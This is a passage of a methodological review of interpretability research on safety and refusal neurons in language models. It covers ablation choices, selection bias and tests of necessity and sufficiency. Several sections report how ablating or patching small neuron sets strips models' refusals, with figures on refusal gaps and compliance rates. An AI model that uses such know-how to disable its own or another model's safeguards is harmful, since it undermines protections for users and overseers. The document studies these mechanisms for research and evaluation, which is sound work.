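A theorem about sparse autoencoders makes the difference between the two methods more precise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many "latents", only a few of which are active at a time. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study what happens when researchers set one latent to zero. They consider the first-order effect, which is the effect one would predict by assuming that the output keeps changing at its current rate as the latent changes. They prove that, averaged over prompts, this effect is the sum of two terms. The first is minus the latent's average activation times the output's average sensitivity to it. The second is minus the covariance of the activation and the sensitivity, that is, the extent to which they rise and fall together.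 (Where a latent is active at several token positions, one adds up the terms for each position.)

The covariance can be positive or negative, so it can add to the first term, cancel it or outweigh it. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the first term for a substantial share of the latents they tested. A small effect from zeroing is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The size of the change to the activations doesn't predict the effect well either. When Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, zeroing one latent raised the probability of "Turkish" from 34.9% to 40.3%. Zeroing another latent, which a standard discovery method had ranked first, barely changed the probability, although it altered the activations four times as much.

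The same algebra applies to a neuron. Let m be its activation and g the output's sensitivity to it, and let m̄ and ḡ be their averages over the test prompts. If the replacement value is a constant r, the average first-order effect is

effect ≈ (r − m̄)ḡ − cov(m, g)

The replacement value r appears only in the first term. If r is the neuron's average over the test prompts, that term disappears and only the covariance remains. If r is zero, the term is −m̄ḡ, which can be large even for a neuron whose activation never changes. In the two-neuron example, the sensitivity is always 0.5 and the covariance is zero, so every number in the table comes from the first term.

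The formula only approximates the effect of a real ablation. It predicts the direction of the effect well for single latents, where Guo and colleagues' gradient-based predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the ablations that changed the output. It is likely to be less reliable for thousands of neurons at once, because their combined effect can push the model far from the point where the sensitivities were measured. Latents are also inactive on most tokens by design, which tends to make the covariance large relative to the average. Many neurons are active more often, so the average will matter more for them.

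### Opposite errors in the two tests

Spoofing can make a chosen set of neurons look more necessary and less sufficient than it is. When researchers ablate the set, any damage from spoofing adds to the measured effect of losing those neurons. When they ablate everything else, the chosen neurons receive distorted input and may fail to produce the behaviour even if they would produce it with normal input. Researchers then have to keep more components to restore the behaviour, so the set ends up larger than it needs to be.

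García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, provide evidence for this second effect. They looked for the smallest part of GPT-2 Small that could still perform a given task. Working from the last layer to the first, they ablated one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured how much further the next-token probabilities moved from those of the original model. If the increase was below a threshold, they removed the component permanently.

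At the same threshold, mean ablation generally left a smaller model than zero ablation. On the task of predicting the third letter of an acronym, García-Carrasco and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the parameters with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy with two attention heads and all the MLP layers remaining. Removing 66% left three heads and six MLP layers, with 83.6% accuracy. They suggest that zeroing a component is more likely than setting it to its mean to give later layers input unlike anything they normally receive.

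Li and Janson found a similar pattern when they searched GPT-2 Small for circuits, which are small networks of connected components. They kept 1,000 connections and ablated the rest. The best circuit they found with optimal ablation deviated 62% less from the full model than the best one with mean ablation, and 88% less than the best one with resample ablation. How sparse a behaviour appears therefore depends partly on what researchers substitute for the ablated components.

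Mean ablation can also understate a component's importance. Replacing a component's output with its mean adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and if the mean comes from prompts for the task, this vector may do part of the task. For example, a fixed vector that makes capital letters more likely would help if the task is only to complete acronyms.

Using averages over harmful prompts could make a sufficiency test for refusal meaningless. If both neurons in the example take these averages, the total is 1.5 on every prompt and the model always refuses. Researchers who tested only harmful prompts could then keep no neurons and still see the model refuse. Averages over harmless prompts avoid this problem because they do not supply the extra push towards refusal that harmful prompts produce. Optimal ablation carries a similar risk, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring out mechanisms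 the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping many unused mechanisms, but a constant can trigger refusal without an elaborate mechanism.

### Evidence that the choice matters less

The two methods sometimes agree in practice. In their study comparing circuits across six tasks, Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with zero ablation and then repeated them with mean ablation. For the means, they averaged each neuron's activation at each token position over altered versions of the prompts with different correct answers. The comparison covered five models and sets of neurons chosen by two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to estimate the effect of patching a neuron. The sets typically contained hundreds or thousands of neurons, as many published safety sets do.

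| | EAP-IG, zero | EAP-IG, mean | RelP, zero | RelP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 29.4 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Switching from zero to mean ablation barely changed average necessity and made the neurons look somewhat more specific to their tasks, as one would expect if zeroing does some general damage that also affects other tasks. Necessity fell most in the two Llama-3.2-3B models with RelP, from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. Across individual pairs of tasks and neuron sets, accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP. Individual results therefore changed more than the averages, but the overall conclusions held.

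One reason may be that Li and Subramani's measure of necessity includes a random control. If zeroing causes similar spoofing in the chosen set and the random one, much of it cancels out. Less of it cancels if the chosen neurons have much higher average activations, because zeroing them then changes the stream more. The tasks may also matter, since they include arithmetic, logic and multiple-choice questions but not refusal or toxicity. The comparison also doesn't test sufficiency, where zeroing everything outside the chosen set is a much larger intervention.

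### Neurons in reward models

At least one study of safety-related neurons reports both ablations, setting neurons to zero and setting them to their average. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examine reward models, which score answers to guide a chat model's training. They trained some reward models to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones, starting from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. In each model, they ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

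The table gives the percentage of answer pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. Guessing would give 50%. The figures for the intact model come from validation data.

| Starting model | Harmless, intact | Harmless, zero | Harmless, mean | Helpful, intact | Helpful, zero | Helpful, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 70 | 62 | 74 | 69 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 72 | 52 | 73 | 71 | 51 | 41 |
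| GPT-2 Large | 72 | 68 | 79 | 69 | 65 | 46 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 71 | 57 | 69 | 70 | 61 | 34 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72 | 49 | 22 | 73 | 58 | 71 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74 | 52 | 68 | 75 | 50 | 40 |

Mean ablation gave much less consistent results than zero ablation. For the harmlessness models, Tanwar and Atanasova report variances of 9.5 to 30.4 with mean ablation and 0.1 to 3.5 with zero ablation. They therefore used zero ablation for the rest of their work. In those experiments, zeroing the harmlessness neurons lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on safety tasks by an average of 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks.

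The low variance of zero ablation is a practical advantage, but it does not make the method more accurate, since a method that introduces the same error every time also gives consistent results. In five of the six harmlessness models, mean ablation left accuracy at most six points below the intact model's, while zeroing usually lowered it substantially. From those five models alone, one could conclude that the neurons matter mainly for their constant contribution.

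The helpfulness models do not fit that explanation, since mean ablation did more damage than zeroing in four of the six. It also pushed the accuracy of several models well below 50%. Deleting information should move a model towards guessing, so an accuracy of 22% or 34% suggests that the replacement values themselves distorted the scores. One possible cause in the SmolLM2 models, which have gated layers, is that Tanwar and Atanasova define activation as the gate's output, σ(kᵢ · x), without the second factor, wᵢ · x. If they fixed only the gate at its mean, the neuron's output would still vary with the prompt, but the gate could no longer switch it off. This would not explain the low scores of the GPT-2 models, which have no gates.

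They also compared their selection by average activation with a version of Chen and colleagues' change score, and preferred average activation because ablating the neurons it selected did more damage. But they ablated neurons by setting them to zero, which, for a given average sensitivity, has a larger first-order effect on neurons with higher average activation. The test therefore favours selection by average activation. The same concern applies to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' importance score, which also relies on zeroing. For two neurons with value vectors of equal length, like A and B in the example, that score would always rank A first.

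## What goes wrong when neurons are chosen and tested on the same data?

If researchers pick the neurons with the highest scores on a set of prompts and then measure those neurons' effect on the same prompts, they will overestimate the effect. A high score comes partly from the neuron's real influence on the behaviour and partly from luck in which prompts were in the set. That luck inflates the measured effect when researchers reuse the prompts, but not when they use new ones. Statisticians and neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping.

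### Double dipping in neuroscience

A brain scanner typically records activity in about 100,000 small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and researchers often single out those that respond to whatever they are studying. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 134 imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It found that 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, which uses the same data for selection and testing, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The papers' main claims may still be right, since the distortion could be small or affect only a side result.

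To show how large the distortion can be, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels whose activity differed between conditions, then split the data in half, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the object's category and the task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. This happened because the test half had already influenced which voxels they selected.

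Selecting voxels without the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category of object fell to about 75%. The task result was therefore an artefact, and the object-category result was real but exaggerated.

### A worked example with 350,000 neurons

In a language model, the noise comes from the choice of prompts rather than from measurement, since the same prompt gives essentially the same activations every time. For example, a neuron that responds to the names of drugs will seem important for refusal if several of the prompts happen to mention drugs.

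Suppose a model has 350,000 neurons, about as many as Qwen3-4B, and that none of them affects refusal on average. Each neuron's score is then pure noise, which we can take to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best 50 are those above a cut-off c that a neuron exceeds with probability 50/350,000, or 0.000143. This gives c ≈ 3.63. If φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c, the average score above the cut-off is

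φ(c) / 0.000143 ≈ 0.000553 / 0.000143 ≈ 3.9

On new prompts, the same 50 neurons get new noise, so their average is about 0, give or take 0.14.

Now suppose the neurons do have real effects, which vary with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise. The best 50 then average about 5.5 on the prompts used to choose them and 2.7 on new ones, so half of the apparent effect is noise. In general, if real effects have standard deviation τ and noise has standard deviation σ, the share of the score that remains on new prompts is τ² / (τ² + σ²).

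Using more prompts reduces σ. Going from 16 to 200 divides it by about 3.5, which would lower the average in the pure-noise example from 3.9 to 1.1. These figures are only illustrative, because real neurons' scores are correlated and aren't exactly normally distributed.

Correcting for the number of neurons tested makes it more likely that the selected neurons have some effect, but their scores still exaggerate its size. With 350,000 neurons, the standard Bonferroni correction would require a score of about 5.1, and pure noise would rarely produce even one score that high. But a neuron with a real effect of 4 would pass only if noise added at least 1.1 to its score, and the average score of such neurons that passed would be about 5.6.

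### Why a random control does not help

Studies of safety neurons often compare the chosen neurons with a random set of the same size. In the pure-noise example, 50 random neurons average about 0 on the original prompts, while the chosen 50 average 3.9. The difference is about 27 standard errors, so a significance test would give a tiny p-value even though no neuron has any effect. The random neurons weren't selected for high scores, so their average doesn't have the same bias. Matching the number of neurons in each layer doesn't remove this bias from the comparison.

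A random control shows whether any set of neurons of the same size would have the same effect, and the comparison is fair if both sets are tested on new prompts. Chen and colleagues chose neurons on one dataset and ran their random control on another, so selection bias cannot explain their small p-values.

### Held-out prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another. If prompts are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. They have to choose the neurons again each time, using only the other parts.

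*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of attention heads, separates its data more thoroughly than most work on neurons. The researchers first replaced each head's output on one set of prompts and kept the heads for which this changed the model's answers in the expected direction. They then ranked those heads on a second set. They kept the data for both steps separate from the final test data and from the data used to construct replacement values, so that no step could benefit from reused names or sentence templates. Separating templates matters because changing a single name leaves a prompt nearly the same. For refusal, the equivalent would be to hold out whole categories of harm as well as individual requests.

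*Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons that represent truthfulness, also names double dipping as a risk and separates selection from the statistical analysis.

### Shuffled labels and random networks

Another remedy is to run the whole procedure where there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Without correcting for the number of voxels they tested, they found some that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends similar checks for research on language models, including shuffled labels and networks with random weights.

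Suppose that researchers score neurons by how much more active they are on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. To run a shuffled-label control, they reassign the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random, score every neuron again, take the new best 50, and put them through the same test as the original set. The new labels mean nothing, so whatever effect the new set has does not depend on telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. After B repetitions, the p-value is

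p = (1 + number of shuffled runs with an effect at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. In the pure-noise example, the shuffled sets would also average about 3.9, so the original set would not stand out. Each repetition has to redo every choice the researchers made, such as how many neurons to keep.

Shuffling works only if it changes the scores. Swapping the labels of the two models would not affect Chen and colleagues' change score, which ignores the direction of a change. One could instead train another DPO model on the same pairs of answers, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped at random. Neurons that change just as much in that model are responding to further training in general. Training this extra model would take more compute than shuffling.

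Comparing a model with random networks can reveal errors that testing on held-out data does not. In an experiment reported in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using each layer of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. They used 1,000 sentences and cross-validation. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer.

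Cross-validation removed the bias from testing on the training data, but the results still did not show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. This is probably because the words of a review already reveal much about its sentiment, and even random layers preserve some of this information.

Some results pass this control. When the researchers used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the last layers did significantly better than random ones.

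### Less visible forms

Even if researchers choose the neurons on separate prompts, they can reintroduce the bias by using the test prompts to decide how many neurons to include, which layer to edit or how strongly to intervene. Suppose they try ten settings that are equally good and report the best result. If the errors are independent, that result will overstate the setting's true effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average. For a refusal rate near 50% measured on 200 prompts, this is about five percentage points. The bias is usually smaller when every setting is tested on the same prompts, because the errors are then correlated.

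Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity by slightly changing the activations of many neurons. To tune the strength of the intervention, they compared versions that changed 55%, 60% or 80% of them. They recommended 55% because it gave the best balance between low toxicity and good text, but they measured toxicity for this comparison on the same prompts they used for their main results. With only three settings and 1,199 prompts, the bias is probably small.

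Circularity can also come from how researchers measure the behaviour. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) look for refusal neurons by scrambling letters in the key words of harmful prompts, such as "metahmphetamine" for "methamphetamine". They multiply the resulting change in a neuron's activation by how strongly its value vector favours opening words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", over ones such as "Sure". The neuron's score is the root mean square of this product over 16 prompts.

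Liu and colleagues then judge the chosen neurons mainly by the refusal gap, which is the model's average score for the same refusal words minus its average score for the same compliance words. Ablating neurons that promote "Sorry" will tend to make "Sorry" less likely on any prompt where they are active, including new ones, so held-out prompts do not remove this form of circularity. Removing it requires a different measure, such as whether the full response gives harmful help. By that measure the neurons looked much less important, since the model almost never complied with harmful requests after ablation.

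The choice of words also affects which neurons the method finds. When Liu and colleagues used an entirely different refusal word, only 30% of the selected neurons stayed the same.

### How the main studies divide their data

| Neurons | Data used to choose them | How the researchers set the number | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, safety neurons | HH-Harmless | Results on BeaverTails | BeaverTails and three other benchmarks |
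| Liu and colleagues, refusal neurons | 16 harmful prompts | Results on the same 16 prompts | The same 16 prompts, 200 from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench |
| Yang and colleagues, four neuron groups | 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts | All neurons that met a criterion | The same 1,199 prompts |
| Yang and colleagues, toxic neurons | Jigsaw comments | Twice the number in an earlier study | The 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts |

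Chen and colleagues have the cleanest design of the three studies. They chose and tested neurons on different datasets, and they judged responses with a cost model that played no part in the selection. But they settled on 20,000 neurons because that number recovered over 90% of the safety gain on BeaverTails, so the result on that benchmark partly reflects their choice. The other three benchmarks, where the average recovery was lower, give a fairer test. The bias from this choice is probably small, since safety improved gradually as they patched more neurons and no single cut-off stood out.

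Liu and colleagues report several of their main results on the same 16 prompts they used to find the neurons, including a 64% drop in the refusal gap. On 200 new prompts from HarmBench, the drop was 56.6%, so most of the effect is not due to selection bias. The drop on the original prompts was 49% rather than 64% when they measured the gap using the highest-scoring word in each group instead of the average.

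The order of the neurons held up less well than the set as a whole. Ablating the top two neurons lowered the gap by about 14% on the original prompts, but ablating the top ten lowered it by only 1.8% on HarmBench. This may be because a root mean square gives a lot of weight to single prompts. A neuron that contributes 4 on one prompt and nothing on the other 15 gets the same score as one that contributes 1 on all 16. HarmBench also contains different kinds of requests, so selection bias may not explain the whole difference.

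Liu and colleagues also chose 50 neurons using each random half of their prompts, and 47 appeared in both sets. If the selection were pure noise, the expected overlap would be far below one neuron. This shows that the selection is stable, but not that it is specific to harm, because neurons that react strongly to any misspelling could also rank high in both halves. Scrambling harmless words instead would help show whether the neurons respond to harm or to misspelling.

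Their work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, compares old and new prompts more directly. They doubled the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B and counted how often the model corrected a false claim:

| Test prompts | Normal | Doubled | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 prompts used to choose the neurons | 56% | 88% | 32 |
| 50 new prompts | 44% | 72% | 28 |
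| 200 prompts from TruthfulQA | 49% | 63% | 14 |

The difference between 32 and 28 points is less than one prompt out of 16, so there is little sign of selection bias here. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions about common misconceptions. This suggests that the type of prompt mattered more than whether Liu and colleagues had used the prompts before.

Yang and colleagues used the same 1,199 prompts to choose their four neuron groups, calculate the patched-in activations, and measure toxicity. Together, the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to the toxicity direction fell during DPO, which in Llama-3.1-8B is 239,460 neurons, about half of the total. Averaging over so many prompts leaves little noise in each neuron's score, and choosing half of all neurons is much less selective than choosing the best 50. If the scores were pure noise, the chosen half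 would average only 0.8 standard deviations from zero.

However, small errors add up in such a large set, because selection biases them all in the same direction. They would total about 191,000 for the 239,460 neurons, compared with about 194 for the best 50. Only a test on new prompts would show how much this matters in practice.

DPO may also shift many activations for reasons unrelated to toxicity, and some of those shifts will happen to lower it. Because the shifts are real, patching in only the helpful ones could reduce toxicity on any prompts, so testing on new prompts would not solve this problem. This selection may partly explain why patching the four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO itself did in two of the four models. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that the patch leaves out neurons whose shifts increase toxicity. Applying the same selection rule to a model trained on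 randomly swapped pairs would show how much of the reduction comes from the rule itself.

In the same study, however, Yang and colleagues chose the toxic neurons with a probe trained on separate comments, so selection bias did not inflate their finding that these neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect.

### Separate data do not make a set unique

Even if a set of neurons passes every test on new prompts, other sets might pass too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If researchers ablate B by setting it to 0, A still produces the correct output every time, and B does the same if they ablate A. Researchers who ran only the first test could conclude that A carries the behaviour, and any amount of new data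 would confirm that A is sufficient. Looking for the smallest sufficient set doesn't help them choose between A and B, because each is a single unit.

A different intervention shows that both A and B matter. When the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if the other unit alone determined the output. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but in a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would reveal an alternative set.

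## Are the neurons necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, or both?

Ablation studies provide good evidence that some small sets of neurons are necessary for the usual wording of a model's refusals. The evidence that any small set is sufficient for refusal is much weaker, partly because papers use "sufficient" for three different tests. Two toy models show how a neuron can have one property without the other.

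### Two toy models

Suppose a model's refusals depend on two neurons, A and B, and that both fire on every harmful request. The OR model refuses if at least one of them fires, while the AND model refuses only if both fire. The table shows the response to a harmful request after each ablation.

| Ablated | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses |
| A | Refuses | Complies |
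| B | Refuses | Complies |
| A and B | Complies | Complies |

Each neuron is sufficient but not necessary for refusal in the OR model, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND model. Ablating both neurons has the same result in either model, so researchers who ablate only the whole set can't tell whether one neuron is enough for refusal or all of them are needed.

Patching can distinguish the OR model from the AND model. If neither neuron is firing and researchers patch in A's activation from a harmful request, the OR model refuses and the AND model does not. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that each kind of experiment misses some components. Disrupting components one at a time finds both neurons in the AND model and neither in the OR model, while restoring them one at a time does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining both kinds of experiment to recover the complete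 structure.

The difference also affects how sparse a behaviour appears. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the smallest set of connections that reproduces a model's output needs only one connection from each OR gate. If any one of 20 neurons can trigger refusal, the smallest sufficient set is a single neuron, but an attacker would have to disable all 20 to prevent refusal.

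The same work describes a third type, the ADDER gate, in which every input contributes to a total. This resembles a feed-forward layer, whose neurons all add to the residual stream. A sum can behave like either toy model, depending on the threshold for refusal. If A and B each add 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives the OR model and a threshold of 1.5 gives the AND model.

A neuron may therefore be necessary for some refusals but not others. A blatant request might push the total so far above the threshold that losing one neuron makes no difference, whereas a borderline request might need every contribution. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures when searching for components. If researchers record only whether the model refuses, a neuron that tips the total over the threshold can look like the only one that matters.

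### How redundancy hides necessity

To find two neurons that can replace each other, researchers would have to ablate them together. Testing every pair is impractical because Qwen3-4B has 350,208 neurons, which form about 61 billion pairs. There are far more combinations of three or more neurons.

Some components contribute little until others are ablated. In research that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a component normally contributes 10 units, ablating it would then lower the output by only 3. Ablation would still show an effect, but it would greatly understate the component's contribution in the intact model.

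Liu and colleagues found a small example of redundancy in Qwen3.5-2B. The model corrected a user's false claim on 14 of 16 prompts. Ablating one neuron stopped one of these corrections and ablating another stopped two, but ablating both stopped five, two more than the sum of the separate effects.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tries to address this problem by searching repeatedly. After confirming a set of safety neurons, the researchers fix them at their average activations on safe queries and search again. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across ten models, the first round found 38% to 78% of the final set.

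The neurons found in later rounds may not all be backups. Each round uses newly trained probes and newly drawn control neurons, so a neuron that narrowly missed the cut-off in one round could pass in the next. To show that a neuron is a backup, researchers would need to show that its contribution grows when they ablate the others.

The final sets contain 48 to 130 neurons, but this count treats the two inputs of a gated neuron as separate neurons, and the search also covers attention outputs. Fixing these neurons at their safe averages lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the rate fell from 93% to 6%, so nearly all refusals depended on the set. In Qwen3.5-9B, it fell only from 98% to 90%. Either most refusals in that model don't depend on a small set of neurons, or three rounds were not enough to find all the backups.

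### Three tests of sufficiency

The strictest test of sufficiency keeps the chosen neurons and ablates everything else. If the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, the set is sufficient for the behaviour, given whatever the researchers left running. If they ablate only feed-forward neurons, for example, the attention layers may still produce much of the behaviour. The harmless requests are essential, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may be due to spoofing, where the values substituted for the ablated components disrupt the rest of the model.

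A weaker test is to patch the set's activations from an aligned model into an unaligned one. Everything outside the set still works, so the unaligned model can already process the request and write fluent sentences, and the patch only has to supply what safety training changed. Suppose that in the AND model, B already fired on harmful requests before safety training, and training only made A fire as well. Patching A's activations into the unaligned model would then produce refusals, even though A would fail the stricter test.

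Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching between prompts. Patching activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country, because they behave the same way on both prompts. Chen and colleagues' patching result has the same limit, since it concerns the difference training made rather than the whole behaviour.

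In the third test, researchers raise the neurons' activations on harmless prompts and check whether the model refuses. If it does, the neurons can trigger refusal, which is useful for steering the model, but they may not normally do so. For example, if a refusal requires 5 more units along the refusal direction, a neuron that adds only 0.05 per unit of activation will cause a refusal when researchers raise its activation by 100. The test is more convincing if researchers use activations that the neurons have on harmful requests.

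Some papers use "sufficient" in other ways. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) call neuron rows sufficient if removing them makes a model refuse more often, and state that they don't test necessity. They also mention a study that calls a single neuron sufficient because changing it stops refusal, but this is evidence that the neuron is necessary for refusal, not that it can produce refusal.

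### Perturbation Probing

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu et al., April 2026) reports tests of both necessity and sufficiency on the same 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Its measure of refusal is the refusal gap, which is the model's average score for refusal words minus its average score for compliance words. Each word's score is the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that word. The gap is therefore the dot product of the final residual stream with a direction d, the average vector for the refusal words minus the average vector for the compliance words.

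Let x be a harmful prompt and x̃ the same prompt with letters scrambled in its key words. For neuron i, with value vector vᵢ and activation mᵢ, Liu and colleagues compute

Iᵢ(x) = (d · vᵢ) × (mᵢ(x̃) − mᵢ(x))

and keep the 50 neurons with the highest root mean square over 16 prompts. The formula counts only what a neuron writes directly towards the refusal and compliance words. A neuron in an early layer that affects refusal by changing what later neurons do can score close to zero, however important it is. This may partly explain why the chosen neurons are concentrated in the last fifth of the network.

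Of the 50 neurons, 22 have a positive d · vᵢ, so they promote refusal words when their activation is positive. The other 28 have a negative d · vᵢ, so they promote refusal words only when their activation is negative, which is possible in gated neurons.

Liu and colleagues ran three interventions and two controls:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero the 50 neurons on harmful prompts | Refusal gap falls by 64% |
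| Zero 50 random neurons from the same layers | Refusal gap rises by 0.2% |
| Zero 50 random neurons from early layers | Refusal gap falls by 0.7% |
| Patch the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | Reproduces 89.5% of the gap; the model refuses all 6 prompts tested |
| Patch their normal activations into scrambled prompts | Restores 107.7% of the original gap |

The ablation is evidence that the neurons are necessary, and the controls make it unlikely that zeroing any 50 neurons would have the same effect. But about a third of the gap remains, so other parts of the model also make refusal words more likely.

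The number of neurons needed is less certain. On HarmBench, zeroing the top ten neurons barely lowered the gap, while zeroing the top 20 lowered it by 39.7%. But when Liu and colleagues compared their method with others, zeroing only the top ten lowered the gap by 56.2%.

Patching activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones is the more convincing way to test whether the neurons are sufficient for refusal. But six prompts is a very small sample. Even if the true refusal rate were only 61%, the model would refuse all six about one time in twenty.

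The 107.7% means the gap ended up slightly larger than on the original prompt. The rest of the model was still processing the scrambled text, which must have favoured refusal words slightly more than the original prompt does. Liu and colleagues regard the result as a nearly complete causal account of how scrambling affects the gap.

Neither patching experiment ablates the rest of the network. The neurons are also close to the output, so their copied activations already reflect what earlier layers computed, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination. Patching only the neuron restores "Prize", even though the head is also necessary.

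The 50 refusal neurons may likewise pass on a decision computed in earlier layers. The sum of their direct writes along d predicted that ablating them would change the final stream by −38.5 along d, and the measured change was −37.9. Almost all of their effect on the gap therefore comes from writing directly towards the output words. This is good evidence that the neurons help put a refusal into words, but little evidence of where the model recognises that a request is harmful.

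### From word scores to written answers

The refusal gap concerns only the first word of a response, so Liu and colleagues also had the ablated model answer 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. In 296 cases (57%), the response changed from a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Another 96 responses (18%) became unclear, and only three counted as compliance, all with disclaimers.

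More than three of the answers may be harmful. One of the unclear responses began an article called "The Climate Change Myth", apparently in answer to a request for climate denial, and another began a story after a request to glorify suicide. Even if every unclear response were harmful, the total would be 99, or 19%, and most responses would not give harmful help.

The model still gave warnings after Liu and colleagues ablated 500 neurons. This looks like the OR case in the toy models, since either a stock refusal or a warning is enough to avoid giving harmful help. Removing the neurons behind the stock refusal therefore leaves the model mostly safe. The 50 neurons are necessary for most of the stock refusals, but not for withholding harmful help.

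They also report a seemingly contradictory result, that the same ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the 16 prompts used to choose the neurons. The results probably differ because this count had only two categories and covered only the first 60 tokens, so a warning without a stock refusal could count as compliance. Depending on the test, the same intervention can appear to defeat 86% of refusals or to produce harmful answers to 0.6% of requests.

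The result also shows that the refusal gap can become unreliable once researchers intervene on the neurons that produce it. In intact models, the gap's sign correctly predicted, for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts, whether the model would refuse. After this ablation, the average gap was still positive, which should predict refusal, yet most responses no longer counted as refusals.

The difference between wording and decision appears in other models too. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* compares the fall in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, with the fall in stock refusal phrases. The ratio of the first to the second ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. At 0.09, a 100-percentage-point fall in stock phrases would correspond to only a nine-point fall in judged refusals.

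Ablating only the neurons for a refusal's first token can also miss redundancy between tokens. Liu and colleagues identified separate sets of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a refusal beginning "I can't provide", and the sets barely overlapped. In a Qwen model, ablating the sets one at a time led to compliance on 6, 1, 1 and 0 of 16 prompts, while ablating all four together led to compliance on 15. One would expect this if several parts of the response can each bring the model back to refusing.

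Llama-3.1-8B showed almost the opposite pattern. Ablating the set for the third token alone led to compliance on 14 of 16 prompts, but ablating all four sets led to compliance on only one. Neither toy model can explain this, because in both, ablating more neurons never restores a refusal. Some of the additional neurons may have promoted compliance, or the larger ablation may have damaged the model's ability to answer.

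How much the top 50 neurons matter also depends on the model. Ablating them lowered the refusal gap by 61% in the comparison run on Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

### Keeping only the chosen neurons

Yu, Huang and colleagues reported a version of the strictest test in *SafeEvo* (October 2026). They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B before adding any safety training of their own. The models already refused some harmful requests.

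Instead of scoring neurons, Yu, Huang and colleagues trained a switch for every neuron row in the feed-forward layers while leaving the weights unchanged. The training had three aims:

- With only the selected rows switched on, the model should refuse harmful requests.
- With only the remaining rows switched on, it should comply with them.
- The selected set should be small.

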